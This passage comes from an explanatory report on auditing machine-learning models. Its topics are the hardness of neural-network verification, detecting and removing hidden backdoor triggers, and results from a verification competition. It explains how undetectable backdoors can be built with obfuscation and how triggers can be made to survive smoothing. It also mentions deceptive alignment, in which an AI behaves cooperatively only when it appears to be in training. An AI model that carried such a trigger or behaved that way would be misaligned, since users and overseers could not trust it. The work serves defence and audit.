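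Katz and colleagues introduced gadgets of this kind in 2017, alongside an early verifier called Reluplex. In 2021 Sälzer and Lange proved that the basic problem of deciding whether any input in one region can produce an output in another is NP-complete, even for very simple networks.

### Questions that begin with "for all inputs"

Each ReLU unit involves only two linear cases, so a logical formula about as long as the network can describe everything the network computes. Wurm combines this fact with a theorem that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985, which shows that the sequence of "for all" and "there exists" at the front of a question about such a formula limits how hard the question can be. Showing that a question is that hard takes a separate reduction, and nobody has found one for several of the questions. In the table, Π₂ is Σ₂ with the order reversed, so "for all" comes first.

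| Question about a ReLU network | Form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is it monotone, counterfactually fair or free of interference from secret inputs? | for all inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Does an output of a given kind reveal, to within a set distance, which input produced it? | for all pairs of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Does a trigger from a finite alphabet exist? | there exists a trigger, for all inputs | Σ₂-complete |
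| Can a small change push any input into another class? | for all inputs, there exists a change | in Π₂, hardness open |
| Do two populations produce nearly the same outputs? | for all members of one, there exists a member of the other | in Π₂, hardness open |
| Can new values for a few weights, chosen from a finite grid, repair a violation? | there exist weights, for all inputs | in Σ₂, hardness open |

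For counterfactual fairness, the reduction builds a small lending model. Let g be a signal that equals 1 at a solution of the formula and is 0 everywhere if there is no solution, and let t be a protected attribute with values 0 and 1. The model gives "refuse" a fixed score of 1 and "approve" a score of 2 − 2·ReLU(g + t − 1), and the higher score wins. If the formula has no solution, "approve" always scores 2, so every applicant gets a loan and the model is fair. If it has a solution, "approve" scores 2 there when t = 0 and 0 when t = 1, so the model is unfair because switching the protected attribute turns an approval into a refusal.

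Non-interference needs an even simpler construction. If the auditor marks every input of g as secret, the rule requires g to be constant, and g is constant exactly when the formula has no solution.

These results also show how an auditor can translate the three rules into questions that existing verifiers answer. To check that a bank's model ignores nationality, the auditor makes two copies of the model and gives both the same public inputs, but lets nationality differ between them. A tool that compares two networks can then determine whether the outputs can ever differ.

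### Inputs a system could do without

An auditor may ask whether the bank needs to collect a secret field at all, rather than whether the field affects the output. To show that the field is unnecessary, the auditor must show that no two admissible inputs differing only in that field require different decisions. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves that deciding whether this holds is co-NP-complete for a system described by a logic circuit, even if the system chooses between only two actions.

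Whether a network obeys a rule on every input depends on which inputs are allowed. Simas studied a fixed classifier of handwritten digits that reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out inputs, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction. On all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, 15 were needed. For each of the four extra blocks, there is a pair of inputs that match on the original 11 but get different predictions. An auditor who relied on the held-out data would have concluded that five blocks were unnecessary, when only one was.

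This audit was feasible because the classifier is a decision tree. Each leaf assigns a single prediction to a box of input values, so the auditor only has to check whether boxes with different predictions overlap on the retained blocks.

Restricting the admissible inputs can also mean that more than one smallest set of fields is enough to determine the decisions. Suppose nationality and country of birth always agree in the applications a bank accepts, and its decisions depend on them. The bank can drop either field without changing a decision, but not both, so an audit that tests one field at a time would find each one unnecessary. There is always a single smallest sufficient set if every combination of values is admissible, but if some combinations are missing, deciding whether any set within a given size suffices is Σ₂-complete.

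### There exists a patch, for all images

Someone who plants a trigger in an image classifier typically uses a small patch of fixed pixel values that makes the network output a target class whatever the rest of the image shows. An auditor has to determine whether any patch has this effect on every image that carries it. A 3-by-3 patch at a known position has 2⁹, or 512, possible patterns if its pixels are black or white, and 256⁹, or about 5 sextillion, if they can take 256 grey levels. Each pattern needs its own proof covering all images. At 100 seconds per proof, the black-and-white patterns would take 14 hours. Even at a thousandth of a second per proof, the grey ones would take 150 billion years.

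Wurm reuses the clause-counting network to prove that the problem is Σ₂-complete for finite alphabets. In the example above, let the patch cover input a, let b be the rest of the image, and give the target class a fixed score of 2.5. If a = 0, no value of b satisfies the formula, so the clause count never exceeds 2. The target class therefore has the highest score on every image, which makes a = 0 a trigger. If a = 1, the count reaches 3 when b = 1, which exceeds the target class's score, so a = 1 is not a trigger. Finding a trigger in such a network means choosing values for some of a formula's variables so that no choice of the others can satisfy it, a problem already known to be Σ₂-complete.

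A robustness verifier checks only the "for all" part of the question. Polynomially many calls to one can't determine whether a trigger exists unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. If they could, a polynomial-time program with access to an NP solver would decide every problem in Σ₂, and the hierarchy's higher levels would collapse to the same class. The theorem applies to patches whose size can grow with the image. For a patch of nine black-and-white pixels at a known position, 512 calls are always enough because there are only 512 possible patches.

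A single call to a verifier can sometimes rule out every patch. If the verifier proves that one photograph of a stop sign keeps its label whatever values the nine pixels in its corner take, then no patch in that corner can force every image into a different class. This check leaves only nine inputs free, and an honestly trained network may well pass it. But a network with no trigger may have no such photograph, because different patches may fail to change the labels of different images. The extra level of difficulty comes from networks that have neither a trigger nor such a photograph.

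The same idea works for triggers that succeed on most images rather than all. If an auditor draws 500 random images from outside the target class and proves that 100 of them resist every patch in the corner, then with 95 percent confidence no patch there succeeds on more than about 83 percent of such images. Pham and Sun also combined sampling with verification in 2022, to certify that no trigger of a given shape reaches a given success rate. A 3-by-3 patch has 900 possible positions on a 32-by-32 image, so checking them all takes much more computation than checking one corner.

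Wurm's theorem doesn't cover triggers whose pixels can take any real value, and the clause-counting network shows why. The clause "a or not a" holds whether a is true or false, so a patch that covers a has no black or white trigger. But at a = ½ both signals are 0, the count drops to 0, and the target class wins. Wurm suggests this may be why scanners that search over continuous pixel values often reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted. Whether these are false alarms depends on which patches an attacker could use. With 256 grey levels, level 128 is close enough to ½ to work on this network, so the alarm would be justified.

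Wurm's theorem is about the worst case over all networks, while the cryptographic result on undetectable backdoors is an average-case result about networks altered in a particular way. Both concern detection, and removing a trigger without finding it is a separate problem.

### Small changes to the weights

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves the result mentioned earlier, that verification stays hard in the worst case even after random noise is added to every weight. In the clause-counting network, a solvable formula and an unsolvable one may differ in output by only 1, however long they are, and noise in thousands of weights could exceed that difference. The proof therefore starts from a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard even to distinguish a formula whose m clauses can all hold from one in which every assignment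 breaks at least a tenth of them.

A network with four ReLU units per clause turns this into a gap that grows with m, the number of clauses. Its maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at once. With the threshold halfway between the two cases, the maximum is at least m/60 (about 0.017m) above or below it. Soltanalian then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The starting weights lie between −1 and 1, so this is roughly the error from storing a weight near 1 as a 16-bit floating-point number. On average, the noise can move the output by less than 0.01m. The chance that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), or about 1 in 270,000 for 100 clauses. Networks with slightly wrong weights can therefore be as hard to verify as the originals.

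An auditor may also want a guarantee that covers every small change to the weights, for example because chips that compute with analog signals reproduce each weight only approximately. Wurm proves that checking this is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. The equations are linear when the weights are fixed, because they multiply the unknown inputs only by constants, but they contain products of unknowns once the weights can vary too.

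In the worst case, looking for a weight error that leads to an unsafe output remains this hard even when only very small errors are allowed, and even for networks without ReLU units, which are otherwise easy to verify. The proof requires the network to use some weights in two places, as convolutional networks do. It is not known whether the search is this hard for networks that use each weight only once.

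### Bounding and splitting

Practical verifiers avoid checking most of the pieces individually by proving bounds that hold on many of them at once. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the rule is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This calculation, called interval bound propagation, is fast but doesn't settle whether the network obeys the rule, because it ignores that the two units can't both be positive for the same input.

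Splitting the problem settles it. If x is positive, the second unit is off and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit is off and the output is again at most 1. Linear bounds do even better here. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and the total is exactly 1, so it proves the rule without splitting. In a deep network the lines fit less closely and the slack accumulates from layer to layer, so most verifiers combine the two techniques in a method called branch and bound:

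1. Search for an input that breaks the rule, usually by following gradients. If the search finds one, stop.
2. Compute bounds on the output over the whole region. If they prove the rule, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the region, either by cutting an input's range in half or by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases for some unit. Bound each part, and keep splitting the parts that remain unsettled.

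A verifier is sound if it never certifies a network that breaks the rule, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Linear bounds alone are sound but incomplete, because they can fail to prove a rule that the network obeys. Branch and bound on a ReLU network is complete, since a linear program gives the exact answer once every unit is fixed as on or off. In the worst case, branch and bound has to solve exponentially many subproblems, as the hardness results suggest.

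### What verifiers solved in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 verification competition. The regular track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe.

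| Networks and rule | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Violated | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: correct advice over ranges of positions and speeds | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Text filters: same label for rephrased sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Database and video streaming: error limits and monotonicity | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 194 | 0 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier: same label after pixel changes | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
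| Tiny ImageNet classifier: same rule | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers: same rule | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic sign classifiers: same rule | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Vision transformers: same rule | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every question about VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62 percent of those about transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the VGG-16 questions let only a single pixel vary, so few units can switch on or off. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformer benchmark also excluded images that simple bounds could settle and those for which an attack succeeded, so 62 percent is a success rate on difficult cases.

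One of the competition's benchmarks provides a less selective test. Before choosing the benchmark's questions, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It timed out on 5 percent of the questions overall and 14 percent for the worst classifier, leaving an auditor not knowing whether those images are safe.

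The original 2017 checks on ACAS Xu took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes per question. Four tools also settled all 100 questions in a benchmark made from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. These results are consistent with the hardness theorems, because random formulas of that size are easy for modern solvers and the theorems concern how worst-case difficulty grows with problem size.

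Most of the image results concern much narrower rules than an auditor would like to certify. In the transformer benchmark, a proof shows only that one particular photograph keeps its label if no pixel's brightness changes by more than one step on a 256-level scale. A benchmark of controllers for physical systems requires a rule to hold over the whole range of possible states. The winner settled all 12 of its questions, but those networks have only two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A bank's model with 60 inputs could be verifiable if it is small, but these results don't show that such a model can be verified. Large language models are far beyond this range, so auditors have to examine them by other means.

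A file format released in 2026 can directly express rules that compare two runs of the same network, such as monotonicity and non-interference. The competition's older format couldn't, so designers had to build the comparison into the network itself. One of the first benchmarks to use the new format tested whether ACAS Xu networks were monotone in 50 cases, and four tools found a violation in every one.

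### Incomplete methods and incorrect answers

Kaulen also entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It runs on an ordinary processor, and its results show how far a sound but incomplete method gets. It produced 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982, although it took part in only 17 of the 24 benchmarks. It proved 120 of the 121 rules that the winner proved on a malware detector, 54 of 139 on ACAS Xu, and none of 127 on the CIFAR-100 classifiers. It proved none there partly because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that one pass of linear bounds could settle.

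An auditor with many routine questions can therefore start with the method that needs less computation and use branch and bound only for the questions left unanswered. A developer can make the first method more effective by training the network so that the method's bounds stay tight, but this makes the network less accurate. One of the six classifiers in Kaulen's test labelled 84 percent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify a correct and stable label for 66 percent.

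A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Because nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions in advance, the organizers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that breaks the rule. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds such an input. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, while no other tool reported more than 123. Those proofs may all be correct, but the designers had already removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, so an error could easily go unnoticed.

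Another benchmark tests this directly by planting counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received eight penalties on the 60 questions, and the winner received one. The organizers penalize invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so the penalty counts don't show how many errors would have led an auditor to wrongly clear a network.

SobolBox shows the risk of treating a failed search for violations as proof that a rule holds. It samples a network's inputs, looks for violations near the most extreme outputs, and can report that the rule holds if it finds none. Its developer acknowledges that these reports are unsound. On a benchmark of image generators, SobolBox gave 19 correct answers and two incorrect ones. Each correct answer earned 10 points and each incorrect one lost 150, so its final score was −110.

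In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) point out that verifiers are complex programs and that bugs could undermine their results. Their remedy is to have the verifier write out its proof so that a separate, reliable checker can confirm it. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a long-term goal for the competition, which doesn't yet require them.

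Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one in use. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its results at every step, which can change a decision close to a cutoff. The verifier PyRAT allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Verifying a network exactly as the hardware computes it can be harder than verifying it under exact arithmetic. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that for some rules this is PSPACE-complete, or among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains the entire polynomial hierarchy.

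## Removing a hidden trigger without finding it

A bank that buys a finished lending model may never be able to prove that the model contains no trigger. Deciding whether one exists is Σ₂-complete in the worst case, and cryptographers have shown how to plant one that no efficient detector can find. But the bank can protect itself without knowing whether there is a trigger. It can examine each application as it arrives and set aside any that seems to activate a trigger, or it can process the model's answers so that a trigger has no effect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses an analogy from the cryptographer Or Zamir, who compares this to washing your hands, which removes any germs without your having to check for them first.

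Examining one application is a smaller task than searching for the trigger. If the trigger is a secret reference code, an applicant has to submit the code to use it, so the bank only has to recognise that something is wrong with that application instead of searching 3.7 × 10¹⁵ codes.

### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of defence as a game played with a class of functions that give yes-or-no answers, such as all halfspaces or all decision trees of a certain size.

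1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x*, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin flip determines whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's full description and has to decide which pair it is.

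A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins against every attacker with probability at least 1 − δ. The defender has the outputs of the function it is given, but no true labels to compare them with.

Step 2 is needed, although it seems to favor the defender, since a real attacker would choose the trigger. Without it, the defender could lose even with a very simple class. Suppose each function in the class approves exactly one reference code. An attacker who knew x* before choosing f could let f be the function that approves x*, and f* one that approves some other random code. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function that approves one random code, together with an unrelated code that it refuses. No method could do better than random guessing. The attacker would in effect have removed a trigger from f instead of adding one to f*. Drawing x* after f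 is fixed prevents this.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on ε and d, where d is the VC dimension of the class (the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way). Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is 1 minus a constant times dε, or one half if that is larger. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is far below 1/d.

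The winning method relearns the function from small samples of its own answers:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function supplied. Since f and f* rarely differ, at least four such samples in five contain no input on which they do, so the labels are the same whichever function produced them.
2. Use the sample to predict the answer on the suspicious input.
3. Repeat with fresh samples, and reject the input if most of the predictions contradict the function's actual answer.

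This works because a function with a rare trigger must be unusual within its class, and relearning from a few examples tends to produce a more typical function. When d = 19, as it is for halfspaces over 18 attributes, and the trigger changes one answer in 100,000, each sample can contain 20,000 inputs and the chance of failure is provably at most about 0.3 percent. If the trigger changes one answer in 1,000, each sample can contain only 200 inputs and the bound rises to 28 percent.

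No other method can do much better. An attacker can choose d inputs that the class can label in every combination and let f label them at random. Changing one of the labels produces another random labelling, so the defender can't detect the change.

### Defence in polynomial time

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time. Any polynomial-time learner can replace it if ε is small enough, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Learning here means probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which some function in the class fits the examples perfectly. This is much easier than the agnostic learning that makes subgroup audits intractable. When some halfspace fits the examples perfectly, linear programming can find one in polynomial time, so halfspaces are efficiently defendable even though they are hard to audit.

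A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. One example is a class of 2ⁿ functions, each with random answers. A polynomial-time learner can't predict them, but the class is easy to defend because any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* that rarely differs from f. The proof assumes that every program can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a cryptographic function could replace the random one, but they know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable and not efficiently learnable.

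Decision trees have a defence that is much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random bit strings, the defender can run the tree once on the suspicious input and count the tests.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the trigger may change at most one answer in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). A leaf k questions deep receives one input in 2ᵏ. If x* takes k questions in f and k* questions in f*, then at least one input in 2^(k + k*) reaches the same two leaves as x*, and the trees disagree on all these inputs. So k + k* must be at least 40. But fewer than one random input in 1,000 takes 20 or more questions in f, because at most 1,000 leaves lie that deep and each receives at most one input in 2²⁰. So k is almost always below 20, and k* is then above 20. A defender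 who rejects every input that takes 20 or more questions will be wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer. They want more such defences because their work was motivated by deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively only when there are signs that it is in training. Ordinary training would have produced that behaviour, so relearning might reproduce it, and the trigger need not be random. Mechanistic defences can fail too. A defender might look for a logic gate that receives an unusual combination of values, but Thomas Read found a formula with a single-input trigger in which every gate receives each possible combination at least one-eighth of the time on random inputs.

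Efficient defence is impossible for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. The attacker's f is a scrambled program whose answers look like coin flips to anyone without its key. Once x* is known, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which works on every other input and reveals nothing about the answer on x*. The attacker then builds f*, another scrambled program, which uses the punctured key and has the wrong answer for x* written into it. A polynomial-time defender who has both the program and the trigger can do only negligibly better than guessing.

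This limit is purely computational. The two programs differ on one input in 2ⁿ, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. A defender with the original key would also win, because they could compute the right answer on x* immediately. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest studying defenders who know something about how the function was made.

### Correcting an answer with queries at other points

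Goldwasser and colleagues instead let the attacker choose both the model and the input, but not the true function or the data distribution. The defender can only query the model, and tries to replace its answer instead of flagging it. Their method builds on work from the 1980s on correcting programs that are wrong on a few inputs.

Suppose a bank's model estimates applicants' risk of default, and the true risk in percent is 10 + 2a + 3b, where a and b are rescaled features. An applicant with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 has a true risk of 10.7 percent, but a trigger makes the model output 2. The bank ignores that output. It runs the model at a random point and at a second point on the line from the applicant through the first, then extrapolates back to the applicant. In this table the second point is always twice as far from the applicant as the first, so the estimate is twice the first output minus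 the second.

| First point (a, b) | Model's output | Second point (a, b) | Model's output | Estimate for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3 | 11.7 | 0.6, 0.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| 0.3, −0.3 | 9.7 | 0.4, −0.7 | 8.7 | 10.7 |
| −0.2, 0.2 | 10.2 | −0.6, 0.3 | 2 | 18.4 |

The model is also wrong at the last point, which makes one estimate wrong, but the median is still 10.7. To make the median wrong, an attacker would have to corrupt a large share of all points, and the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test.

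This argument requires each queried point, taken by itself, to have the same distribution as an ordinary applicant. Otherwise the attacker could corrupt a region that the bank queries often and applicants rarely occupy. Choosing the second point uniformly along the line would create such a region. If 60 features are spread uniformly over a ball and the applicant is at the centre, half of the second points would fall within half the radius, where fewer than one in 10¹⁸ ordinary applicants lie. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose the distance r with probability proportional to r^(n−1), where n is the number of features, and prove that this gives the second point the right distribution.

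With many features, both points then tend to lie far from the applicant and close to each other, so extrapolation magnifies errors by a factor of about n. To guarantee an answer within δ of the truth for every applicant, the basic method needs a model that is within δ/(20n) of the true outcome at least 99 percent of the time. A bank with 60 features that wants every score to be accurate to within one percentage point needs a model that is usually accurate to within 0.0008 percentage points.

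Even then, the attacker can place the answer anywhere within δ of the truth, which could change the decision for an applicant close to the cutoff. A refined method uses some labelled examples to measure the attacker's bias and subtracts it. This prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer, provided the attacker has not tampered with the noise in the true outcomes. The magnification falls to about n^0.9, or about 40 for 60 features, ignoring constants.

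### What the true function must be like

The guarantee for the linear method requires the inputs to be uniformly distributed over a known convex region and the true outcomes to be close to a linear function of them. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a modest sample, but it generally has to assume that the true outcomes are close to linear. If default risk isn't, the guarantee doesn't hold, even if the model was trained honestly.

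In return, the basic method needs no labelled examples, and its number of queries does not grow with the number of features, n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. With 60 features, the method may not reduce the amount of data the bank needs. It draws 320s pairs of points, where a larger s makes failure less likely, while 61 noise-free examples are enough to determine the function. The method could still be worthwhile if labels are slow to obtain, as they are for a lender that has to wait years to see who defaults.

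The saving is larger for polynomials. Learning a polynomial of degree d in n features takes about nᵈ examples, while correcting one takes a number of queries proportional to d. The defender queries d + 1 points on a line through the input, fits a polynomial in one variable and evaluates it at the input. But this can magnify the model's error by a factor of up to (nd²)ᵈ, again ignoring constants. With 60 features, that factor is 57,600 at degree two and about 160 million at degree three, so the model would have to be almost exactly right nearly everywhere.

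The magnification comes from small errors in real-valued answers. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, describes the older version for arithmetic modulo a prime, where an answer is either right or wrong. If the model is wrong on at most one input in 3(d + 1), all d + 1 answers are right at least two-thirds of the time, so the defender recovers the exact value by repeating the process and taking the most common result. For a linear function (d = 1), the model can be wrong on up to one input in six.

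Goldwasser and colleagues also give a method that produces an entire clean model when the features are yes-or-no. It requires the true function to be close to a weighted sum of parities in which every nonzero weight has magnitude at least τ. Finding a parity from noisy random rows is thought to be infeasible, but an algorithm by Goldreich and Levin does it in polynomial time if it can choose its queries. The defender uses this algorithm to list the parities with large weights in the supplied model, discards the model, and estimates the weights again from clean labelled data. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list, so tampering has almost no effect on the result.

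The accuracy requirement is strict here too. A decision tree of depth at most three meets the condition on the true function, but the supplied model must then be wrong on no more than one input in 2,304. For depth ten, the limit is one in 38 million.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that when inputs can follow any distribution, a learner that can query the true function gains almost nothing over one that only sees random examples. A correction method that worked for every distribution would therefore be no faster than learning from scratch, so the bank could train its own model instead.

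### When mitigation is possible and detection is not

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detection with mitigation. They assume that the model's trainer is honest and that the attacker only crafts inputs to make the model fail. A detector must flag any input on which the model is wrong. A mitigator can either flag an input or return a correct answer of its own.

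For classification, where each input has one right answer, a detector can be converted into a mitigator and vice versa. A defender with a detector can return the model's answer together with the detector's flag. A defender with a mitigator can compare its answers with the model's and raise a flag if too many differ. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) had already proved a similar result for slightly altered inputs, but with a conversion that takes too much computation to use. Tramèr still used the result to check published claims about 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied an inefficient classifier far more robust than the state of the art.

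The comparison fails for generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers and two good models will usually give different ones. Gluch and Goldwasser built a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection isn't. Each question has a difficulty k, and a valid answer is any item whose difficulty is at least k + √k (with the root rounded down). A model needs on the order of k training examples to answer questions of difficulty k. The answer to one question can serve as the next question.

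Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 examples. The attacker starts with an easy question and repeatedly feeds the model its own answers, which after about 200 rounds produces a question too hard for the model. Half of ordinary questions are encrypted in a form that allows computation without decryption. The attacker encrypts the hard question too, so no efficient detector can tell it from an ordinary one, even with many more examples than the trainer had. But because the question is only slightly too hard, the defender can answer it by building a slightly stronger model, using a number of fresh examples on the order of √10,000, or 100. This defense works as long as the attacker has far fewer examples than the trainer.

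The result depends on three advanced cryptographic tools and concerns a task constructed only for the proof. It also doesn't cover a malicious trainer. Gluch and Goldwasser note that detection and mitigation may not be equivalent in that case, even for classification.

### From these functions to large networks

None of these guarantees extends to a large neural network as it stands. A ReLU network can imitate any Boolean circuit with a modest increase in size, so the impossibility result for circuits also applies to the class of all ReLU networks. This is a worst-case result. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense.

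Relearning and voting would be possible in principle but would take impractical amounts of data and computation. The VC dimension of a class of networks grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If the VC dimension is a billion, keeping the proof's bound on failure below 2 percent means training about 900 networks on 300 billion examples each. The learner must also be guaranteed to succeed, and no efficient learner with that guarantee is known for networks in general.

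Correction by random queries faces a different obstacle, because nobody has shown that the tasks of large networks have the structure it needs. To correct a language model's answer to a request, the defender would need several other requests, each distributed like an ordinary one, whose correct answers together determine the correct answer to the original. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language allows this in any meaningful way. Paraphrasing is not enough, because paraphrases stay close to the original and an attacker could design a trigger that survives rewording.

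The same weakness affects randomized smoothing, a practical method that runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If 90 percent of the copies get the same answer, the smoothed answer is the same for all inputs whose distance from the original is less than 1.28 times the standard deviation of the noise. Smoothing removes triggers that affect only isolated points. But an attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy, and the smoothed answer for that input will then be reliably wrong.

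### Removal experiments on language models

Researchers have meanwhile tried to remove triggers from language models without a guarantee of this kind. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes three methods:

| Method | What the defender does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning an adapter (a small set of parameters added to customise a model) | Finds the directions in the adapter that carry the trigger's influence and removes them, without retraining it | Attack success fell from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent |
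| Isolating the trigger during training | Adds specialised blocks, steers the malicious behaviour into one of them and switches it off before use | In most tests, attack success fell from 100 percent to between 0 and 10 percent |
| Comparing planted triggers | Plants various triggers in copies of the suspect model, suppresses the components they share and briefly retrains the model on ordinary tasks | Removed several kinds of trigger without knowing them in advance |

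The isolation method has the broadest reported testing, covering four model families, three types of attack and two types of task. It requires control over training, so it could protect a company that customises a model on data someone may have poisoned, but not a bank that buys a finished model. The comparison method suits the bank better because it requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

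Antipov reports no proven bound for any of the three, only success rates against the attacks the researchers tried. An attacker who knew the method might design a trigger to survive it. A 10 percent chance that an attack still succeeds is also too high if the attacker can keep trying, because 22 independent attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success.

The researchers could measure these rates because they had planted the triggers themselves. A bank that applies the same treatment to a purchased model can confirm that the model still works on ordinary applications, but without knowing the trigger, it can't test whether the treatment removed anything.

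## Estimating a property from a limited number of queries

An auditor who can't prove that a model never misbehaves can still estimate how often it does. Suppose an auditor with black-box access to the bank's model wants to know its approval rate. The auditor submits n randomly drawn applicants and computes the share approved. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this share differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). About 18,400 applicants are therefore enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence. The bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity, so auditing a network with a trillion parameters this way takes no more queries than auditing a rule with one cutoff.

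Comparing two groups takes more queries because both rates have sampling error. About 37,000 applicants from each group are enough to estimate the gap between their approval rates to within one percentage point, and about 1,500 from each to within five. The number of queries grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error.

### Three billion samples for one in a billion

Bounding the rate of a rare failure takes fewer queries than this, provided the auditor sees no failures. If a model fails with probability p on each random query, the chance that n queries all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were 3/n or more, that chance would be at most e⁻³, or just under 5 percent. So after n queries without a failure, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

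If 300 random queries produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a billion takes 3 billion queries without a failure, or about 35 days at a thousand queries a second. If one of those 3 billion queries produces a failure, the bound rises to about 1.6 in a billion.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled. If the bank's trigger is the secret ten-character reference code, an auditor who submits 3 billion applications with random codes will almost certainly miss it. The bound will still be true, because only one random code in 3.7 × 10¹⁵ works, but an applicant who knows the code will get a loan every time. The same problem arises without tampering if the auditor sampled applications from one country and the bank then starts lending in another.

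### When the auditor knows what kind of model it is

Suppose the auditor knows that the bank approves everyone whose income exceeds some cutoff, but not what the cutoff is. The auditor can sort 10,000 applicants by income, submit the middle one, and keep halving the range that must contain the cutoff. After 14 queries the auditor knows every decision and can compute the approval rate of any group without querying further.

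Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study how far this idea extends. They assume that the auditor knows the distribution of applicants and the class of models the bank's model belongs to, so only queries are scarce. Their clearest result concerns linear models (halfspaces) when each group's features follow a normal distribution. After rescaling the features so that they are independent and have standard deviation 1, the auditor proceeds as follows for each group:

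1. Submit the average applicant and record the decision.
2. Change one feature at a time until the decision flips, using repeated halving to find the distance at which it does.
3. Combine these distances to find how far the model's boundary lies from the average applicant, which determines the approval rate.

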